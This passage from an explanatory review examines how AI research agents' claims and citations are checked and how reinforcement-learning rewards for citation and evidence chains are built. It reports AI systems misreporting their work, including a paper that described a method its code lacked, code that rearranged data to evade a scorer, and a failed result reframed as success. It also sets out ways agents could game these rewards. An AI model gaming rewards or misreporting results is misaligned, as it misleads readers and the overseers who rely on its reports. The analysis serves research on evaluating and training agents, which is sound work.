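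More importantly, the check shows only that a reference exists. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a real paper can be cited for something it never claimed, and leave testing for this to future work. ScientistOne's own Claim Verifier does compare citations with their sources, but it uses only the abstracts, even though the system has read many of the papers in full. It could therefore miss a limitation that appears only in the body of a paper. The table has no figure for citation support, the main difficulty for research agents that work from the web.

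#### Numbers, methods and rules

ScientistOne's writer also links each sentence that contains a number to a line in the experiment log, and a program checks whether the two match. Of 639 numbers, 627 matched, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as a hardware specification that the program wrongly treated as a result. But the check allows a difference of 5%, so a reported score of 87.3 would pass against a logged score of 84. That difference may be enough to change which of two methods looks better.

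The zero for rule-breaking code depends on a vote by five judges. The audit flagged one of AI-Researcher's papers for code that rearranged data in a way the scoring program did not detect. Meng and colleagues found the same trick in one of DeepScientist's papers and one of ScientistOne's, but only two judges flagged the first and one flagged the second, so neither counts in the table.

ScientistOne had one mismatch between method and code. The paper it wrote described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" in which a language model guided the search, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. The Claim Verifier missed this. Meng and Pfister's blog post uses the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems got wrong. The paper about ScientistOne attributes the example to ScientistOne itself, so an agent that relied on the blog post would attribute the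 error to the wrong system.

### Better reports and better-supported reports

A higher quality score isn't evidence that a report's claims are better supported, though a system that organizes its evidence well may also write better reports. An automatic reviewer accepted 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers and no more than 2 from any other system. Meng and colleagues credit the Claim Verifier with preventing claims that contradict a paper's own data. This may partly explain the result, but ScientistOne also reads more literature and plans its experiments differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of verification. In the rejected papers, Meng and colleagues found exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which the verifier doesn't fully cover because there is no number to compare.

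*VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent designed to keep a map of the concepts in a question, with notes on what it has found about each and what is still missing. When a new finding contradicts an earlier one, the agent records the contradiction and keeps both findings. If a page is relevant but doesn't seem credible, the agent looks for an authoritative source to check it against. The checks described so far mostly ignore contradictions between findings and the credibility of sources.

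VeriTrace also stores each piece of evidence as a record containing a verbatim quotation, a summary, the page's address and the search that led to it. It stores these records without further rewriting by a model, so later steps can't distort them. Similarly, the repair in AI-Q replaced an agent's notes with extracts. A misleading quotation or an unreliable page can still enter the store, because the model that reads the page selects the quotation and rates the source.

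With the same model in each system, VeriTrace beat the strongest competitor on DeepResearch Bench by an average of 4.8 points for insight and 1.8 points overall. These scores measure the quality of the report. The benchmark measures citation accuracy separately, and an insightful report can do badly on it. The gains suggest that VeriTrace's structure helps an agent explore a question, but they don't show that sources support more of the agent's claims.

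### A proposal for auditable claims

Rasheed and colleagues approach the problem from the reader's side. In their February 2026 paper, they argue that agents can now produce reports so cheaply that tracing the claims has become the expensive part. They propose a standard with four measures:

- **Provenance coverage** concerns how many claims have a recorded link to evidence.
- **Provenance soundness** concerns whether the linked evidence supports the claim.
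- **Contradiction transparency** concerns whether the report reveals conflicts in the evidence.
- **Audit effort** concerns how much work a reader has to do to check a claim.

The first two correspond roughly to Google's completeness and correctness. The other two cover something support rates leave out. A report can cite a good source for every claim and still omit a study that disagrees, or link to a 300-page document without a page number.

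To make these measurements possible, Rasheed and colleagues propose that agents maintain a graph of claims and evidence as they write, with checks running throughout. The graph would record whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, which ordinary logs leave out. Because this is a proposal for how to design and evaluate agents, it doesn't come with test results like those for Sauron, PRIME or ScientistOne. A model would also have to label the links in the graph, and could mislabel them for the same reasons that agents miscite pages now.

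One of their examples shows why the graph should include the original question as well as the evidence. Sakana's first AI Scientist set out to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used more computation, so it failed. The paper nevertheless presented the result as "improved training efficiency", with accuracy as the main evidence. A reviewer who checked the accuracy figures against the logs would have found them correct, and would have needed a link back to the original goal to catch the error.

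## Training rewards for citing and completing the evidence

Developers can also train the model to check more, instead of building the checks around it. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a question, a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Many search agents have learned from a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. This reward is easy to compute, but it doesn't depend on how the agent reached the answer.

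Researchers have proposed three kinds of reward that take the evidence into account. The first scores the citations in a report, the second scores the whole chain of evidence, and the third gives credit to individual searches. They tested these on small open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models trained to answer hard search questions score far below the best current systems, so their results are most useful for comparing the rewards.

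### What an answer-only reward teaches

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a shortcut. One training question starts with a charity that raises money for three health organizations. One is a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse", in a former capital city known for its stone buildings. The city's bus depot gives access to a major highway, and a scenic stretch of the highway later became a separate road. The question asks who took over that road in the early 1970s.

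An agent trained with the answer-only reward never identified the charity, the hospital or the city. It guessed that the city was Ottawa or St. Paul but didn't follow up. It found the Thousand Islands Parkway in Ontario, which fits the last few clues. It then correctly answered that the St. Lawrence Parks Commission took over the parkway, which earns the full reward.

The same habit fails when the last clues fit many answers. A question from BrowseComp asks for the nationality of a journalist who got help with a novel from a multilingual spy. After 37 rounds, the agent hadn't identified the spy, but it answered "American" and cited a page about David Ignatius, an American journalist who writes spy novels. The right answer is Australian. The journalist was Godfrey Blunden, and the spy who helped him was the Soviet officer Nadezhda Ulanovskaya. The cited page supports the claim that Ignatius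 is American, so the citation would pass a check against its source.

The usual training method makes the problem worse. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts each question several times, often eight, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every step in it, so training reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a verified answer. Shortcuts are also safer because long attempts risk exceeding the length limit and getting a reward of 0.

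Zhang and colleagues saw the effect in their 30-billion-parameter agent, which they trained with a limit of 64,000 tokens and tested with limits of 64,000 and 128,000. Answer-only training raised its BrowseComp score from 12.2% to 16.0% at the lower limit, but reduced it from 20.5% to 18.9% at the higher limit, where there was more room to verify.

Correct answers often rest on partial evidence. In *EG-GRPO*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) sampled eight attempts at each of 320 training questions and measured what share of the required facts the agent's searches had found. The median was 42% for correct attempts and 26% for wrong ones. Skipping facts isn't always a mistake, since a few clues may be enough to single out an answer, but attempts that found more evidence were more often correct. In *STAMP*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report accuracy of 18% for attempts that found none of the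 target evidence, 31% for those that only identified the right people or places, and 69% for those that also verified how they were connected.

### Scoring the citations in a report

An answer-only reward needs a short answer to compare, so it doesn't suit long reports. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write reports by scoring them against lists of criteria. A language model writes the first criteria for each question from search results, then compares the agent's attempts during training and adds criteria that separate the good ones from the bad. The agent also earns smaller rewards for searching, for using the right format and for its citations.

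The citation reward has two parts:

$$\text{citation reward} = 0.6 \times \text{average } F_1 + 0.4 \times \text{share of valid citations}$$

A citation is valid if it points to a snippet that the agent really retrieved. To calculate F1 for a claim, a judge model gives it two scores. The support score *r* is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The relevance score *p* is 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if they aren't. The two combine as:

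$$F_1 = \frac{2rp}{r + p}$$

F1 is 0 if both scores are 0. A claim without a citation gets a *p* of 1 and an *r* of 0 if it needs a citation or 1 if it doesn't. Four claims from the invented report on the Marden Bridge would score as follows.

| Claim | Citation | *r* | *p* | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | Archive page with the date | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Salt has weakened its cables. | Inspection report that says "may have" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
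| The county will replace the cables in 2027. | None, but it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The bridge will then be 96 years old. | None needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 0.67 and both citations are valid, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.80. If the agent invented a source for the third claim, only two of its three citations would be valid, and the reward would fall to 0.67.

After reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65% to 91% and its citation recall from 52% to 72% on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the citation reward. The many calls to the judge slowed training, so Shao and colleagues switched the reward off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps, when it had stopped improving. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped.

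They also trained two copies of the model from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The copy without it scored slightly higher on average across four benchmarks (61.2 against 60.6). Shao and colleagues conclude that the criteria, not the citation reward, produced the gains. That is reasonable for overall quality during these steps, but they didn't test removing the reward from the first 650. The later drop also suggests that citation quality can decline once the reward is removed.

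#### What DeepRubric changes

DeepRubric, a training method that Zhu and colleagues developed, gathers documents before writing the question and criteria, whereas DR Tulu starts with a question and works out what a good answer should contain. DeepRubric splits a topic into ever narrower subquestions and retrieves documents for each, producing a tree with about 39 end points on average. A model then picks about five of these and uses them to write the research question and about seven criteria, so that the criteria match both what the question asks for and what the documents can answer.

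DeepRubric's criteria seem better at detecting factual errors than criteria written from the question and search results. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and made a corrupted copy of each by changing three to five facts, such as names or dates. The original scored higher than its copy in 93.9% of pairs under DeepRubric's criteria, compared with 86.8% under the other criteria.

DeepRubric's citation reward keeps the 0.6 and 0.4 weights but replaces the share of valid citations with a longer formula:

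$$v \times m \times (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)$$

Here *v* is the share of valid citations, and *m* is the share of cited passages that are long enough to be meaningful. The spread *d* measures how evenly the citations cover the report, and *n* rises with the number of different sources until it reaches 1 at six sources. The four bridge claims cite only two sources, so *n* is 0.33. Their reward would be between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on *d*, instead of 0.80.

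The judge is fairly lenient. Under its instructions, a claim is partly supported if more than half of it matches the source, even if a small part contradicts it. The sentence that dated the closure of the Amazon investigation to February 2024 could therefore score 0.67, the same as a sentence that leaves out a hedge.

DeepRubric, a model trained by Zhu and colleagues, averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks after 750 GPU hours. They compare it with a version of DR Tulu that averaged 68.2 after 9,700 GPU hours. The finished DR Tulu averaged 69.8 after about 27,000. DeepRubric's citation precision was about 3 points higher than the 9,700-hour version's, and its citation recall was 1.5 points lower. Zhu and colleagues did not separately test the effect of the changes to the citation reward.

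### Scoring the whole chain of evidence

A citation reward can give full marks to a report that leaves out half the evidence. Zhang and colleagues address this with citation-aware rubric rewards, which measure how much of the chain of evidence the agent has established. Before training, a language model takes a question with several hidden links, like the one about the parkway, and splits it into single facts, with placeholders for the hidden names. One fact might be that hospital A is in city B, and another that city B was once a capital.

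After each attempt, the program puts every fact through three checks:

1. **Names.** The final response must name everything the fact refers to. If the response never names the city, every fact about the city fails.
2. **Support.** The program finds the pages cited in the response and collects what the agent saw of them during its search. A judge model decides whether this text supports the fact with the names filled in.
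3. **Connection.** The fact must link to the final answer through other supported facts. If the agent finds a real hospital with a suitable name in the wrong city, the facts about the hospital may have support, but they don't lead to the parkway.

The chain score is the share of facts that pass all three. In the attempt that skipped the city, only the facts about the highway and the parkway could count.

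The names don't have to match the ones the question's creators had in mind, so developers don't need an answer key for the hidden links. However, a wrong name can pass if the cited pages happen to support it.

#### Combining the chain with the answer

C-GRPO, the training method built on this score, gives an attempt a reward only if its final answer is correct:

$$\text{reward} = \text{answer} \times \left[(1 - \alpha) + \alpha \times \frac{\text{chain score}}{\text{best chain score in the group}}\right]$$

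The answer is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and α sets how much the chain matters. Zhang and colleagues use 0.3.

Suppose a question has ten facts, and an attempt connects five of them for a chain score of 0.5. The best attempt in the group connects eight, for a score of 0.8. The first attempt's relative score is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Its reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.625 = 0.8875 if its answer is correct, and 0 if its answer is wrong.

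A correct guess with no evidence still earns 0.7, and thoroughness raises the reward only for correct answers. The reward also measures thoroughness relative to the other attempts, so a correct attempt that connects only two of the ten facts gets the full reward of 1 if no other attempt connects more.

#### Results

Zhang and colleagues trained models of two sizes on 2,234 questions and tested the models on four sets of search questions: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with a limit of 128,000 tokens.

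| Model and reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| 4B, answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 4B, answer and chain | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| 30B, before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| 30B, answer only | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| 30B, answer and chain | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

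The chain reward raised accuracy over the answer-only reward by an average of 8 points for the smaller model and 6 for the larger one. With the 64,000-token limit, the gains were 5.1 and 2.6 points. During training, agents given the answer-only reward made fewer and fewer searches and page visits, except for a brief rise. Agents given the chain reward also made fewer at first, but the number then kept growing.

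A better test of checking is how much evidence the agents found on questions they all answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues took BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the larger model had solved and counted the facts that passed each check. Each question had 10.1 facts on average.

| Training of the 30B model | Named | Supported | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
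| Answer only | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Answer and chain | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The answer-only reward made the agent less thorough than it was before reinforcement learning, even on questions it got right. The chain reward made it more thorough, but the agent still failed to connect almost half of the facts to the answer. Of the 8.2 facts for which it named everything needed, 1.6 weren't supported by the pages it cited, and another 1.4 had support but no link to the answer. These counts use the same three checks as the reward, so they may partly reflect the agent's skill at satisfying the checks. In a manual review of ten attempts, the judge was correct on 98% of the names and 95% of the support decisions.

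#### Which parts matter

Zhang and colleagues trained more versions of the smaller model to see which parts of the reward were necessary. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks.

| Version of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full version, α = 0.3 | 36.6% |
| No check for names | 34.3% |
| No check for connection | 31.9% |
| α = 0.1 | 30.8% |
| α = 0.5 | 32.4% |
| Answer only (α = 0) | 28.7% |
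| Chain reward for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

The connection check matters more than the check for names. According to Zhang and colleagues, agents trained without the connection check learned to collect facts about things that fit one clue but were unrelated to the answer. A weight of 0.5 may distract the model from answering correctly.

Rewarding well-researched wrong answers can hurt training, as the last row shows. When a group contains few correct attempts, a wrong attempt with a decent chain can score above the average, and GRPO then reinforces the whole attempt, including the wrong conclusion. Xu and colleagues also tested a reward based on how many of the hidden names an attempt found. It led to an overall accuracy of 20.9%, compared with 24.1% for the answer-only reward.

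### Giving credit to individual searches

The chain reward still gives each attempt a single number, and GRPO uses it to give every step the same credit, whether or not the step helped. Xu and colleagues found that 83.5% of the steps in correct attempts produced none of the target evidence, while 7% of the steps in wrong attempts produced some. Two methods try to give more credit to the useful steps.

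STAMP works backward from the citations in the final response. For each training question, it has a list of the hidden names and the relations between them. A judge model checks which cited documents support each item on the list. STAMP then splits 0.03 of credit per supported item equally among its supporting documents and gives each document's share to the step where that document first appeared, up to 0.10 per step.

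STAMP then uses the credit to adjust the advantage, without ever turning a penalty into a reward. Suppose one search was the first to find the only cited documents for two items, which gives it a credit of 0.06. In a successful attempt with an advantage of 1, that search's advantage rises to 1.06. In a failed attempt with an advantage of −1, it rises to −0.94, so training discourages that search slightly less than the other steps.

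**EG-GRPO** gives credit to the first step whose results support a required fact, even if the final response never cites the document. If a question needs eight facts and one search finds two new ones, that search earns 2/8, or 0.25. Earlier steps get discounted credit, since they may have led to that search.

EG-GRPO then compares steps taken from the same starting point, because a third search by an agent that already has four facts is hard to compare with a third search by one that has none. It groups steps where the agents had found exactly the same facts. If there are too few of these, it groups steps where the agents had found the same number of facts, and if necessary all steps for the question. It adds the result of the comparison to the usual advantage, so a useful search in a failed attempt can have a positive total if the step's score is high enough.

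#### What improved

On a 30-billion-parameter model, STAMP raised accuracy over answer-only GRPO by 2.0 points on BrowseComp, 5.5 on BrowseComp-ZH and 3.0 on xbench-DeepSearch. Adding it to the chain reward produced gains of 2.2, 3.5 and 2.0 points. Crediting every step that encountered a document, instead of only the first, removed most of the benefit. Replacing the judge with a program that matched names and keywords lowered accuracy below that of plain GRPO.

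STAMP's results also vary widely with its limit on credit per step. It scored 20.9% on BrowseComp with a limit of 0.10, but 17.9% with 0.05 and 16.3% with 0.15, both below the 18.9% for GRPO without step credit. It would be odd for a small amount of credit to hurt, slightly more to help, and still more to hurt again, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of this pattern, and perhaps part of the gain at 0.10.

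Other teams have rerun these methods, which is a useful check. Xu and colleagues retrained an agent with the chain reward, and Luo and colleagues did so with both the chain reward and STAMP. The table shows each method's average gain over answer-only GRPO, in percentage points, across each study's benchmarks.

| Method | Tested by | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reward (C-GRPO) | Zhang and colleagues, who developed it | +8.0 | +6.0 |
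| Chain reward (C-GRPO) | Xu and colleagues | not tested | −0.4 |
| Chain reward (C-GRPO) | Luo and colleagues | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| STAMP | Xu and colleagues, who developed it | not tested | +3.5 |
| STAMP | Luo and colleagues | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| EG-GRPO | Luo and colleagues, who developed it | +5.0 | +3.6 |

Both methods that another team retested did worse than in their developers' own studies. This may be no one's fault, since the teams used different training questions and some different benchmarks, and developers spend more time tuning their own method than a competitor's. Still, the chain reward's gains of 6 to 8 points look optimistic, and another team needs to test EG-GRPO's lead.

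These figures are also based on correct answers, an indirect measure of checking. An agent could answer more questions correctly by searching better, without comparing its sentences with its sources any more carefully.

### How agents could game these rewards

An agent games a reward when it raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. It doesn't have to intend this, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well.

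Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision. The copied sentences will match their sources, but a report made of them isn't much of a synthesis. The evolving criteria that Shao and colleagues use can penalize such habits when they appear. DeepRubric's judge may encourage copying, because its instructions describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to the source.

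An agent could game DR Tulu's formula in other ways. In the bridge example, it could delete the unsourced claim about 2027, which would raise its reward from 0.80 to 0.93. This might improve the report, unless the reader needed that fact. The agent could instead add four sentences that need no citation, such as introductions and transitions. Each would get an F1 of 1, and the reward would rise to 0.90 even though the bad claims were still there. If the agent attached a real but irrelevant snippet to the claim about 2027, the reward would stay at 0.80, so the formula doesn't discourage such citations. The main criteria may catch some of these tricks because they score the report's content.

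DeepRubric's filter for meaningful passages prevents agents from earning credit by citing single words or symbols. But its bonus for using six sources gives agents a reason to cite a sixth when five are enough.

**Chain rewards.** An agent could cite a huge number of pages in the hope that some support each fact, so Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 addresses. A bigger weakness is that the judge pools the text from all the cited pages, so a fact still passes if the agent attaches the right page to the wrong sentence. The chain reward does nothing to correct this kind of misattribution, which was common in the commercial agents that Zhan's team studied.

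The agent also earns reward for finding support for every clue, but none for reporting a poor match. In the spy question, for example, one clue is that the spy's husband accidentally blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The agent trained with the chain reward found an article in which an old acquaintance recognized him in Shanghai. It noted the difference in its reasoning but cited the article anyway, without mentioning the mismatch in its response. Zhang and colleagues present this attempt as fully solved. The answer was right, but a careful researcher would have told the reader that one clue didn't quite fit.

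**Step credit.** An agent that earns credit for each useful document might learn to write vague queries, because one broad search can return many of them. STAMP reduces this risk by limiting the credit per step. STAMP and EG-GRPO both give credit for finding a document before the agent has shown that it understood it. STAMP credits the search that first listed the page, and opening the page later earns nothing more. Xu and colleagues chose this because they consider finding the right page the harder part. That may be true of their questions, but in *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 sometimes retrieved a record that contradicted its answer and then ignored it. EG-GRPO could also give credit to that search, although the wrong final answer would still lower the attempt's total.

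All these rewards also depend on a judge model, and an agent may learn to produce what one particular judge scores highly. Shao and colleagues trained one version of their agent without first showing it example reports. It earned a higher training reward than their main version but did much worse on the benchmarks, which use other judges. They think gaming the reward may be part of the reason.

### Questions with known chains and no contradictions

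The chain reward, STAMP and EG-GRPO all rely on synthetic questions. A program typically writes them by following links between people, places and events in a database, then replacing the names with vague descriptions, so developers know which facts the agent should find. Developers have no list of required facts for a user's question about the causes of a recession, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not carry over directly to open-ended questions.

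Skills learned with the chain reward may carry over to report writing, even if the reward itself can't be applied there. Zhang and colleagues had their agents write reports for DeepResearch Bench, where the 30-billion-parameter model scored 37.5 before reinforcement learning, 39.3 with the answer-only reward and 42.0 with the chain reward. These scores don't measure citation accuracy. DR Tulu and DeepRubric train directly on open-ended questions, but a model has to decide what a complete answer contains, and it may leave out something important.

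The evidence behind synthetic questions is also unusually consistent. When Xu and colleagues built theirs, a judge checked that each relation was true and up to date, and that the evidence from two separate routes agreed. This removes errors such as a cancelled merger listed as complete. But it also means the agent only has to find facts on which the evidence agrees, so training gives it little practice in deciding between conflicting sources.

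None of these agents appears to have been tested on planted contradictions like those in *DRNoise*. BrowseComp and the other search benchmarks use the live web, where agents may run into wrong pages by accident, but the scores don't show how agents handled those pages. DeepRubric's test with corrupted reports measures whether the criteria detect false statements, not whether the agent does.

DR Tulu comes closest. Shao and colleagues had GPT-5 write many of its example reports and instructed it to state when sources disagree. They also tested the finished agent on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. One of the four measures was whether the report included at least one statement about how its sources relate, such as one building on or conflicting with another. A report can satisfy this by noting that two papers agree, so the measure doesn't show whether the agent notices a conflict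 or resolves it correctly.

In *EchoSpec*, planted claims led Search-R1, which was trained with an answer-only reward, to search less. Nobody seems to have repeated that test with an agent trained on chains or steps. Such an agent might do better because it has learned to keep looking for evidence, or worse because a false document that confirms several clues looks just like the support it has learned to find.

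Developers could include misleading documents in training. The answer-only reward teaches shortcuts when they lead to right answers, as they often do on tidy synthetic questions. In a collection like the one in *DRNoise*, an agent that copied the false summary would get the answer wrong and receive no reward, so even the answer-only reward would favor checking the records. The training would also need true summaries, or the agent could learn to ignore all summaries.
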